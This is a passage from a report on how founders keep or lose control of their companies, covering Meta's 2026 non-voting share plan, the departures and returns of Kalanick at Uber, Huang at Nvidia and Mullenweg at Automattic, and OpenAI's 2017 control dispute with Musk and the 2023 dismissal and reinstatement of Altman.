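The investors also lost a concession when they defeated the 2016 plan. It included a sunset provision, accepted by Zuckerberg, that would have turned his super-voting shares into ordinary ones if he gave up leadership of the company. Without that provision, he could still leave his job and remain in control.

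### The second attempt, in 2026

Meta revived the idea of non-voting stock in October 2026 for two new reasons. The first was that it had stopped its buybacks to pay for AI data centres and wanted to raise money by selling stock. It could also use non-voting shares to recruit AI researchers and buy companies without diluting Zuckerberg's voting power (Hoffman, 2026, *Meta's new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI*). The second was a proposed California wealth tax that could cost Zuckerberg about $12 billion (Gioino, 2026, *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes*).

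Zuckerberg negotiated with a special committee of three directors, Robert Kimmitt, Charles Songhurst and Tony Xu. He opened in August by asking for 20 Class C shares for every existing share, plus a pay package (Dina, 2026, *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*). At that ratio he could have sold about 95% of his economic stake and kept all his votes. Gerut reports that the committee called the request "excessive" and that its members at one point discussed resigning.

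They settled on one Class C share for each existing share. Zuckerberg could sell 20% of his new shares immediately, but the other 80% only if he sold or converted an equal number of voting shares, so most of his economic stake would remain tied to his votes. He would also have to stay for eight years, according to Dina (2026), in *Zuckerberg would be 'paying to serve' under wealth tax, Meta says*. These terms are much tighter than he first asked for, and tighter than those of 2016.

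Other shareholders did not get to vote. Companies through which Zuckerberg holds his stock signed a written consent on 20 October with 56.1% of the votes, and Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026) told everyone else that "no shareholder meeting will be held". In that document, the board argued that a non-voting share would let Meta raise money and pay staff without diluting any existing holder's votes. It also argued that Zuckerberg's large shareholding already aligns his interests with other investors', so Meta does not have to pay him a salary or stock awards.

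Both sides can overstate how much the plan would affect Zuckerberg's control in the near term. Gerut reports from the filing that Meta could have raised about $700 billion by selling ordinary shares before he lost his majority. That is about five years of capital spending at the 2026 rate. His personal sales also pose little threat to his control. The new shares he could sell at once would equal a tenth of his economic stake, worth about $23.8 billion by the plaintiffs' estimate. If he raised the same sum by selling super-voting shares, his voting power would fall only from about 61% to 58%. The plan would matter more over decades, as Meta issues stock and Zuckerberg gives away his own.

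Shareholders filed a class action on 27 October, accusing Zuckerberg and the directors of breaching their fiduciary duties. They alleged that he had "bullied" the committee by threatening to block any issue of new voting shares and to leave California. If the first threat was real, he was using his existing control to bargain for terms that would prolong it. The plaintiffs also questioned the committee's independence. Xu, who disclosed that he is a friend of Zuckerberg's, had given at least $2 million to a political committee opposing the tax.

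The committee is central to the case because a 2025 change in Delaware law protects most deals with a controlling shareholder if disinterested directors approve them properly and in good faith. But in October 2026 the same court blocked a plan to preserve the voting control of two co-founders of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization* reports that the court found a reasonable chance that shareholders could prove the company's special committee had acted to appease the founders.

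Meta wanted a full trial before the plan took effect on 19 January 2027. The court refused and scheduled a hearing for early January on whether to block the plan temporarily, as Law360's *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing* reported. Meta then agreed not to issue the shares while the litigation continues, and the trial is now set for April, according to Scott (2026), in *April Delaware Trial Will Decide Whether Meta Can Shield Zuckerberg's Voting Power*. Meta says it will defend the plan vigorously and stresses that the board approved it unanimously on the advice of independent directors. Even if the plaintiffs stop the new shares, Zuckerberg will keep the super-voting shares he already has and can still elect every director.

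## Uber, Nvidia and Automattic: attempts to remove a founder who runs the company

Zuckerberg's votes make it almost impossible to remove him, and other founders have wanted the same protection. Aran and Pollman write that Jobs's fall at Apple became a cautionary tale and led many later founders to bargain for super-voting shares or extra board seats. Travis Kalanick of Uber had both but still resigned in 2017. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who had neither, resigned in November 2026, and the board rehired him eleven days later. Matt Mullenweg of Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, regained control 33 hours after his board put him on leave in September 2026.

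### Uber: a founder with extra votes resigns

Kalanick and Garrett Camp started Uber, the ride-hailing company, in 2009. By 2016 investors valued it at about $68 billion, though it was still private.

In February 2017 a former Uber engineer, Susan Fowler, published an account of sexual harassment at the company and wrote that its personnel department had protected her manager. Days later Waymo, a self-driving car company owned by Google's parent company, sued Uber over trade secrets that Waymo said a former employee had taken. A video of Kalanick berating an Uber driver then appeared. In March the New York Times revealed that Uber had used software called Greyball to avoid city inspectors, and the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation.

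Uber hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, to examine its culture. In June the board adopted his recommendations, including giving some of Kalanick's duties to other people. Kalanick went on leave on 13 June. His mother had died in a boating accident about two weeks earlier.

A week later, two partners from the venture capital firm Benchmark met Kalanick in a Chicago hotel and gave him a letter from five of Uber's main investors: Benchmark, First Round Capital, Lowercase Capital, Menlo Ventures and Fidelity. They wanted him to resign immediately and permanently. They also wanted more independent directors and an experienced finance chief. After hours of discussion, he agreed to resign but stayed on the board.

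Uber's super-voting shares carried ten votes each, but others besides Kalanick held them. The table gives approximate holdings, based on Benchmark's later court complaint and press reports.

| | Share of Uber's stock | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Kalanick | 10% | 16% |
| Benchmark | 13% | 20% |
| All five investors, including Benchmark | more than 25% | 40% |

Kalanick was therefore far from a majority on his own. He could control Uber only with allies such as Camp and Ryan Graves, an early executive, although people often described him as controlling it himself. The extra votes didn't put him ahead of Benchmark, which had also bought in early enough to have them. To win a vote of all shareholders, Kalanick would have needed another 34% of the votes, and the five investors only about another 10%.

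Kalanick's right to appoint directors was a better defence. Under a 2016 agreement, he alone could fill three of Uber's eleven voting board seats, and all three were empty. He could have appointed three supporters and forced the investors into a long fight.

The investors had less financial power over Kalanick than SoftBank later had over Adam Neumann at WeWork. Uber lost about $700 million in the first quarter of 2017, but it had roughly $7 billion in cash, enough for more than two years at that rate. But it was short of senior managers, with no chief operating officer or permanent finance chief. A public campaign by its best-known backers would have made managers harder to recruit and an IPO harder to arrange. In his resignation statement, Kalanick said he was stepping aside so that Uber could get back to work instead of being distracted by another fight.

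Kalanick may also have been protecting his own money, since almost all his wealth was in Uber stock. Aran and Pollman argue that a founder who faces strong opposition is often better off stepping down than clinging to the job, and that some founders reach this point sooner than others. Grief may have made Kalanick reach it sooner. His case is weaker evidence about founders with a secure majority, because he would have needed other shareholders' support to survive a vote.

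### How Uber's extra votes ended

Kalanick's old board seat belonged to the chief executive, so when he resigned he appointed himself to one of the three seats he controlled. Benchmark sued him in Delaware on 10 August 2017 to eliminate all three. Benchmark said it had agreed to create the seats only because he had hidden serious problems from it, including the facts behind the Waymo lawsuit. It also said he had promised in June to give the board a say over the other two seats, then refused to sign the documents.

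Kalanick denied the claims and accused Benchmark of taking advantage of his bereavement to force him out. Some other shareholders, led by the investor Shervin Pishevar, took his side and asked Benchmark to sell its shares. At the end of August the judge sent the dispute to private arbitration, and no court decided whether Kalanick had committed fraud.

Kalanick then used the power that Benchmark was trying to remove, and on 29 September he filled the two empty board seats with Ursula Burns, a former head of Xerox, and John Thain, a former head of the bank Merrill Lynch. Uber said the appointments came as a complete surprise. The board was about to consider changes that would reduce his influence, and he now had two more directors on it whom he had chosen.

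The changes were part of a planned investment by SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor. On 3 October the whole board, including Kalanick and his two new directors, voted for them. Every share would carry one vote. The board would grow from 11 seats to 17, with two of the new seats for SoftBank and the rest for independent directors, including a new chair. Uber would also aim to go public by 2019. In November, Kalanick agreed that a majority of the board would have to approve any replacements for Burns and Thain. Benchmark agreed to drop its lawsuit once the investment closed.

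SoftBank's group completed the deal in January 2018. The group invested $1.25 billion of new money in Uber at roughly its previous valuation and bought much more stock from existing shareholders, at a price that valued the company at about $48 billion. Kalanick sold nearly a third of his shares for about $1.4 billion.

Kalanick voted to give up his extra votes, but Benchmark gave up its own too, and each had good reason to worry about how the other might use its votes. Both also wanted SoftBank's investment to go ahead, and it gave early shareholders a rare chance to sell stock in a private company. SoftBank could therefore ask for terms that neither side could have imposed on the other. Kalanick left the board at the end of 2019, after selling his remaining shares.

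### Nvidia: what prompted Huang's resignation

Huang had much less formal protection than Kalanick. He had led Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, since co-founding it 33 years earlier, but he owned only 3.58% of it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Jensen Huang built Nvidia into a $4 trillion AI giant*). Each share carries one vote, and the fund managers Vanguard and BlackRock each held about twice as many shares as he did. Nvidia's bylaws let the board remove the chief executive at any time, for any reason. Huang had spoken approvingly of this arrangement on a podcast that January.

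On Sunday 8 November 2026 Jensen Huang publicly admitted that he had been unfaithful to his wife. The New York Times had reported on his close relationship with a Chinese businesswoman whom American intelligence agencies suspected of spying. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud computing company that worked with Nvidia. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (Martin, 2026) reported that the board announced an investigation but initially stood by Huang. Two days later Nvidia's independent directors hired Joon Kim, a former federal prosecutor, and his law firm to carry it out.

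Five major Uber investors, including Benchmark, demanded Travis Kalanick's resignation as chief executive in June 2017. He resigned but stayed on the board, where he had the right to fill three seats. Benchmark sued in August to remove him from the board and cancel those seats. Kalanick filled the two vacant seats in September, appointing Ursula Burns and John Thain. Benchmark dropped the suit in January 2018, when SoftBank's investment in Uber closed. Kalanick left the board in December 2019.

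On 17 November, Jones said that Huang had resigned voluntarily after the disclosure of personal behaviour that broke the company's code of conduct, according to Hanson in *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback*. It isn't publicly known whether directors had asked him to go, but the timing suggests considerable pressure, since he lost the board's backing within four days and offered to come back within a week.

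The security allegations are more serious than the affairs and much less settled. Huamani and Madhani (2026), in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, reported that the Justice Department had not concluded whether the woman was a spy. The department was also criminally investigating Megaspeed over possible breaches of export controls, the rules that limit which chips can go to China. Neither is a finding against Huang. President Trump later cited the attorney general's assurance that officials had no evidence Huang had broken the law, but the investigations were still under way.

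### The board changes its mind

On 17 November, Huang offered to return in a social media post in which he admitted "serious mistakes" in his personal life. Jones turned him down within hours. The board had already hired a firm to find a permanent successor, according to The Hitavada's *Hours after Huang offers to return, Nvidia chair says no plan* (2026).

The refusal did not look reckless at the time. Nvidia reported record quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion that day, about double that of a year earlier, and its shares rose 5.2% in after-hours trading. The Trump administration was divided. Condon and Chan (2026), in *Nvidia rejects Jensen Huang's offer to return as CEO*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called for a clear-out at the company, but that Trump supported Huang the next day.

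Six days later the board voted unanimously to bring him back. Nvidia said the directors had met him several times and were satisfied with his candour and ability to lead. It also said "input from senior levels of the United States government" had made the board confident that he posed no national security risk. Kress returned to being only finance chief, and Jones remained chair.

Trump described his part more bluntly, telling CNBC, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do." According to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026), he had publicly called for Huang's return the night before the announcement and appeared to reveal the decision to a reporter moments before the company did.

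It is hard to tell how much Trump's intervention mattered. He backed Huang on 16 November and the board still refused the next day, so his support alone was not enough. Over the following days, Nvidia's share price fell sharply. Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, reported that some investors feared the AI companies Nvidia supports would weaken without him. Current and former staff and investors signed a petition for Huang's return, and Elon Musk and many other technology founders joined the campaign.

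The other was the government's assurance that there was no security concern. This made the decision much easier for directors to defend, because rehiring a man suspected of having been close to a spy would otherwise have been a serious legal and political risk. The government also decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China, so directors had reason to listen even if nobody threatened them.

Nvidia's shares opened 33% higher, at $165.57, on the day Huang's return was announced. With about 24 billion shares outstanding, the rise added roughly $1 trillion to the company's value, though the price was still 31% below its October record. The rise reflected how much investors thought Huang was worth to the company, or how much they feared a continuing fight over his job.

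Critics said Nvidia's board had betrayed its shareholders by reinstating Jensen Huang, but ignoring a trillion-dollar difference in the value of their stock would also have been hard to defend. In *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), Kathleen Day, a lecturer at Johns Hopkins, said that giving in to pressure to rehire someone who had hurt the company's reputation was "crazy" and that shareholders should demand a new board. Nada Kakabadse, another governance expert quoted in the article, argues that directors lose their independence after about eight years. A governance expert quoted in CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* saw a "lack of courage". The better objection is that the directors acted before their own investigation had finished, when neither they nor the market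 knew what it would find.

Huang returned under slightly more supervision. The investigation continues, a committee of independent directors now oversees security and export controls, and the company is recruiting a chief compliance officer who will report to a board committee rather than to him.

Huang's position could still change. The Wall Street Journal reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission had opened a civil inquiry into whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors. On 1 December Huang answered questions from House committees in private for twelve hours and said he did not believe the woman was a spy (Associated Press, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated*, 2026). The Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee accused him of "willful blindness" to security risks (CBS News, *Jensen Huang's testimony showed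 "willful blindness" over national security risks*). By the next day the congressional inquiry was widening (ABC News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang faces a widening probe as livid lawmakers demand answers*, 2026).

A week before the reversal, Whitehead and Nash (2026), in *The resignation of Jensen Huang marks the end of an era*, contrasted Nvidia with AI companies whose founders hold most of the votes. They argued that Huang remained accountable to an independent board because he held so few votes. They were right that the board could remove him, but it could not keep him out for long once investors and the president wanted him back.

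### Automattic: a board fails within 33 hours

Mullenweg created WordPress, the free publishing software behind more than 40% of websites, with Mike Little in 2003. He founded Automattic two years later to build businesses on top of it, and investors valued the company at about $7.5 billion in 2021. *Inside the 33-hour failed boardroom coup to overthrow Wordpress founder Matt Mullenweg* (Roytburg, 2026) is the main account of the attempt to remove him.

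Automattic's six-member board voted on 9 September 2026 to put its chief executive, Matt Mullenweg, on paid leave. Most of the directors had mentored him for years. Mullenweg told staff on the company's internal Slack that he had voted against the decision and that the finance chief, Mark Davies, had "conspired" with three directors, Ann Dunwoody, Toni Schneider and Sue Decker. Davies took over as interim chief executive, according to Slashdot's *Automattic's Board Forces CEO Matt Mullenweg Into Leave of Absence* (2026).

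Mullenweg's message doesn't fully explain the result, because he named only three of the six directors as opposing him. Under Delaware's default rules, a board decision needs a majority of the directors present, so three votes would have been enough if at least one director was absent. If all six attended, a fourth must have voted against him.

By the following evening Mullenweg was telling staff that he was back in control and the board was again in agreement, according to Slashdot's *Automattic's Matt Mullenweg Claims He's Back 'In Control'* (2026). The three directors he had named left the board, and Davies and the chief legal officer left the company. Dina (2026) reported in *Automattic says Mullenweg is CEO again after three days* that by Saturday Automattic had confirmed him as chairman and chief executive, without explaining why the board had removed him or why he was back.

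Mullenweg hasn't said how he did it either. The most likely explanation is that he controlled a majority of the shareholder votes, through his own shares or through proxies to vote other people's. The three directors who left must have resigned or been voted out by shareholders, since other directors could not dismiss them. In Delaware, someone with a majority of the votes can normally remove directors by signing a written consent, without a meeting or warning. That could easily happen within 33 hours. The directors might also have resigned once they realised he could remove them.

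This explanation fits the account of a person familiar with BlackRock's investment in Automattic, who told Roytburg that they had learned of the board's move from the news and could not understand how Mullenweg had reversed it. If Mullenweg had needed votes from outside investors, he would probably have contacted a large one such as BlackRock. But the directors might have backed down for some other reason, such as a threat by important staff to leave, and no public document shows why they did.

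Later that month Mullenweg named a new board, according to *Automattic names a new board after failed attempt to oust Mullenweg* (Dina, 2026). This also suggests that he has the votes, since a chief executive without them usually can't choose the people who supervise him. It isn't proof, because Jobs largely chose Apple's new board in 1997 even though he held almost no Apple stock.

The directors have not explained their motives. Many people have looked for an explanation in Mullenweg's legal fight with WP Engine, a company that hosts WordPress sites. WP Engine sued him and Automattic in October 2024 for attempted extortion and later added antitrust claims, which could triple any damages it wins. It has also asked the judge to punish Automattic over the loss of devices that held Mullenweg's messages, though the judge said in October 2026 that he was leaning against doing so. A board might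 well want to distance the company from a chief executive in that position. The chief legal officer's departure is consistent with a disagreement over the case, but it does not show that there was one.

The lawsuit may also have made Mullenweg harder to remove. In late 2024 he offered money to employees who disagreed with his approach if they resigned, and 159 accepted. The directors who tried to remove him two years later therefore had fewer potential supporters among the staff.

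### What each founder needed from others

| | Kalanick | Huang | Mullenweg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | about 16% | under 4% | not public |
| Who could withhold something he needed | Investors: their public support, and later SoftBank's money | The board: his job. The government: its assurance on security | Directors and senior officers: their cooperation and legal cover |
| Did formal votes settle it? | No | Only in the boardroom | Probably, but this is unconfirmed |
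| Result | Lost the job for good | Back after 11 days | Back after 33 hours |

Neither Kalanick nor Huang could have won a shareholder vote without a lot of help, and their fates differed mainly because of whom outsiders supported. Uber's most prominent investors wanted Kalanick gone, while Nvidia's investors, many of its staff and the president wanted Huang back. Sam Altman returned to OpenAI in 2023 with similar outside support. Such support is unreliable protection because it depends on people still thinking the company needs its founder.

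Mullenweg apparently needed much less help to keep his job. He stayed on even though his finance chief, his top lawyer and at least half his board left after the attempt to remove him. If he did have a majority of the votes, those colleagues could make his work harder by leaving, but had no lawful way to keep him out.

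## OpenAI: a dispute over who would control AGI, and a dismissal that was reversed

A nonprofit with no shareholders controlled OpenAI, so no founder could collect a majority of the votes as Zuckerberg did at Facebook. The founders still fought over control. In 2017 Elon Musk asked for a majority stake and the chief executive's job in a planned for-profit company, and he left a few months after the others refused. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him four days later.

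### A charity that needed billions

In May 2015 Altman, who ran the start-up programme Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that probably nothing could stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email appears in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Altman and Musk announced OpenAI that December, with themselves as co-chairs. Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer. Ilya Sutskever, whom Musk had helped recruit from Google, led research.

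OpenAI's certificate of incorporation set up a non-stock corporation, so donors got no votes however much they gave. Musk doubted this structure from the start and told Altman that an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably be better, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published in response to his lawsuit.

By the summer of 2017, the researchers had concluded they needed much more computing power. Sutskever estimated that AGI could be built with less than $10 billion of hardware, still far more than a charity with 55 staff could expect to raise. He, Brockman, Altman and Musk all came to favour creating a for-profit company, and they spent about six weeks negotiating over who would control it.

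### What Musk asked for

Musk wanted to be chief executive and to hold more than half of the equity. Shivon Zilis, his go-between with OpenAI, told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about having 50% to 60%. In an email of 13 September, Musk proposed that he would appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats elected by the ordinary shareholders. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as new investors and independent directors joined.

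| Size of board | Musk's seats | Other three founders' seats | Everyone else's seats | Musk's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, at the start | 4 | 3 | 0 | 57% |
| 12, his rough target | 4 | 3 | 5 | 33% |
| 16, which he thought more likely | 4 | 3 | 9 | 25% |

Musk called 25% his minimum comfort level and said that if everyone else on such a board opposed the founders, "we should probably lose". But under his proposal he would have named four of the first seven directors, and a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two directors could therefore block an appointment, so Musk's majority could have ended only with his consent. His co-founders could also have blocked new directors, but that would have left him in control. The email contained no sunset provision or similar term to end his majority.

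On 15 September Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the purpose, called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies.

### Sutskever and Brockman object

Five days later, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that they had nearly accepted Musk's terms, partly because they were thinking about the value of their own shares and had not taken seriously what would happen if they succeeded. They said the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI".

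Musk had said that he did not want to control the final AGI, but Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman thought the negotiation showed otherwise. For example, he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, while also saying that he hated the job. They expected him to keep his control as AGI came closer, whatever he intended at the time. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever and Brockman told him that, given this danger, it made no sense to create a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose.

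Musk had apparently told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because the company would "be much more important than any individual" once it was on track to build AGI. A researcher who resigned at that point would give up any influence over the system without stopping it. This is the earliest dispute described here in which founders argued about controlling an AGI as well as a company.

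They had doubts about Altman too. They could not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, since his stated reasons kept changing. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* presents these questions as a precursor to the trouble in 2023. But in the email they also praised Altman for acting as a counterweight to Musk, and for standing his ground on long-term control when they had been ready to avoid the subject.

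Musk replied nine minutes later, "Guys, I've had enough," in the exchange that Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces. He told them they could start something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would not fund it until they firmly committed to stay. Otherwise, he said, he was a fool providing free funding for their start-up. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

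### Musk leaves

Musk's money gave him great influence. According to Brockman's private notes from that November, Musk said he had not expected to provide 70% of OpenAI's cash. In October, Zilis had relayed new terms under which Musk might resume funding. He wanted two more seats on the nonprofit's board, a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time, and an agreement not to recruit staff away. They never accepted these terms.

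Brockman wrote in his notes on 6 November that "the true answer is that we want him out", referring to Musk. OpenAI published the notes in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) after Musk's lawyers had quoted parts of them, and acknowledged there that Brockman and others had considered removing Musk from the board. They decided against it, and Sutskever thought it would be morally wrong. Musk wanted to merge OpenAI into Tesla, which he said could provide a billion-dollar budget immediately, but OpenAI's staff did not want to work there.

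On 31 January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He said goodbye to the staff on 20 February. Fortune (2023) fairly describes his exit as the end of a power struggle, but it was not an ouster as this report uses the term, because nobody removed him and he turned down a continuing role that gave him less than he wanted. Musk could withhold money, and the researchers could refuse to work for him. Their refusal proved more effective because Altman found other money, much of it later from Microsoft.

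### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who by then ran the rival AI company xAI, sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft in 2024. He testified in April 2026 that "it's not OK to steal a charity," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that he said he had supported a for-profit entity, but not one that overshadowed the nonprofit and enriched its leaders. He sought up to $134 billion. He also asked for Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

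OpenAI says that Musk agreed to a for-profit company, registered one, left when he could not control it, and sued once it became a competitor. It also alleges that in 2017 he said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars and talked about his children controlling AGI. Those two claims come from his opponents and do not appear in the emails they published.

The documents support parts of both accounts. Musk did not object to a for-profit company as such, since he had one registered. But Brockman wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him, and that Musk could correctly say that he and his colleagues had not been honest about still wanting a for-profit. OpenAI replies that these passages concerned what would happen if Brockman and his colleagues accepted Musk's terms and later broke them, and that they never accepted them.

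On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict. The verdict form shows that jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder (2026), so the trial did not settle who was right. Musk called the verdict a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. No appeal ruling had been reported by early December.

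### The board's power in November 2023

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that could pay investors a limited return. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the subsidiary by 2023 but had no seat on the board and no vote for its members, because the directors chose their own successors. The board could therefore dismiss the chief executive by a simple majority, and no shareholder could lawfully replace the directors for doing so.

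The board had six members. Brockman was chair, and Altman and Sutskever were the other insiders. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Three other directors, including Zilis, had left earlier that year, which reduced the votes needed to remove Altman from five of nine to four of six.

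Sutskever testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he explains that he had been waiting for a board on which most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. At the outside directors' request, he compiled a 52-page document about Altman's conduct. Many of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, with whom he had long discussed removing Altman.

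### From the dismissal to the return

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive and remove him from the board. They told him on a video call at about noon. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. They named Murati interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman from the board but asked him to stay as president. He resigned that evening, and three senior researchers followed. Microsoft learned of the decision only just before the public did.

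On Saturday investors pressed for Altman's return. OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the dismissal was not about wrongdoing, safety, security or finances, and called it a "breakdown in communication", which left employees with even less idea why the board had acted. The directors were also talking to Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, but the talks came to nothing. Sun (2025), in *Ilya’s 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details*, reports that the directors seriously discussed a merger in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have run both companies.

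By Sunday Altman was back in the office on a guest badge, negotiating. Murati now wanted to rehire him, but the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft.

On Monday, staff published a letter threatening to join them there unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. With Altman and Brockman gone, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley could still outvote Sutskever three to one. But the board had lost the support of its best-known scientist, who was also the only remaining director working at the company.

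Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, formerly of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him. The departing directors won some concessions. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Altman accepted an outside investigation.

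### Staff, Microsoft and the share sale

The staff did the most to reverse the dismissal. OpenAI's value lay mainly in people who could train its models and keep them running, and the directors had no replacements for 700 of them. At Apple in 1985, the executives had accepted the board's decision and the company had kept working. Sutskever had expected something similar at OpenAI, and testified that he had not thought employees would feel strongly either way.

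Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave much easier to carry out. It said it had a job for every OpenAI employee, it already supplied OpenAI's computing power, and it had a licence to use OpenAI's technology. Researchers who moved there could have resumed similar work fairly quickly. Other companies were offering jobs too, but few could offer all of that. Some staff later told reporters they had not wanted to work at Microsoft, so the letter may have been partly a bluff, though the directors could not safely assume that it was.

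The share sale gave employees a financial reason to sign. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' stakes that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. Employees could expect to sell at that price only if OpenAI survived. No one can tell how many signed for this reason and how many out of loyalty to Altman, distrust of the board or pressure from colleagues. The sale went ahead after Altman returned.

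The directors also weakened their own position by refusing to give staff examples of what Altman had done and by not finding a lasting successor. In their letter, the employees accused the directors of saying that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That view was defensible for a charity created to make AGI benefit humanity, but it was unlikely to persuade people whose jobs and savings depended on the company.

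Sutskever and Brockman predicted in 2017 that the ability to leave would stop mattering once the company was on track to AGI. In 2023 it was still enough to reverse the board's lawful dismissal of Altman. It might matter less if AI could do the researchers' work.

### What the review and the testimony added

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, and not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. The firm concluded that the old directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman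 to respond. Altman rejoined the board that month.

Sworn testimony in Musk's lawsuit later gave more detail about the old board's case. Toner said the board acted on a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause, according to Fortune (2026). She said Sutskever's approach to her was a starting point for the decision. Sutskever confirmed that his document accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He stood by having written it, though he had backed Altman's return. The testimony suggests that the dismissal was not simply a sudden panic or a misunderstanding.

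Sutskever's evidence does not prove that Altman lied. Much of it came second-hand through Murati, and he never raised it with Altman before the vote. Toner has said that Altman gave directors inaccurate information about safety procedures and tried to push her off the board over a paper she had co-written. Taylor responded by pointing to the review's conclusions. Altman has conceded only that he should have handled a dispute with a director more gracefully.

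People still disagree about how much the dismissal had to do with safety. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, writes that the exact dynamics remain contested three years later. The directors were supposed to check the safety of OpenAI's work, and part-time directors depend on the chief executive for most of what they know. If they could not trust what he told them, they could not do that job. The dispute about honesty was therefore partly about safety, even though the directors do not seem to have been reacting to one dangerous model.

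### The founders who left

OpenAI's launch announcement named eleven founders. By August 2024 only Altman, Brockman and the researcher Wojciech Zaremba remained. Altman and Brockman still led the company when Musk's case came to trial in 2026.

Most of the others left without a public fight. Trevor Blackwell, Vicki Cheung, Pamela Vagata and Durk Kingma had all left by the end of 2018. Andrej Karpathy went to Tesla in 2017. OpenAI says Musk recruited him after borrowing him and other researchers to improve Tesla's self-driving software. Karpathy returned to OpenAI in 2023 and left again a year later. John Schulman moved to Anthropic in August 2024, saying he wanted to focus on making AI systems behave as intended.

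Only Musk and Sutskever left after losing a struggle for control. Sutskever barely appeared at the office after November 2023 and resigned in May 2024 to start his own company, Safe Superintelligence. Fortune (2025) reports that many safety researchers who shared his views also left, worried that OpenAI no longer cared enough about aligning AI with human interests. Nobody publicly forced them out, but OpenAI lost the people most likely to support another challenge to Altman.

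Altman gained this position without a founder's usual protections. He has no disclosed equity in OpenAI, according to PitchBook (2026), and he is the only executive on its boards.

### The 2025 restructuring

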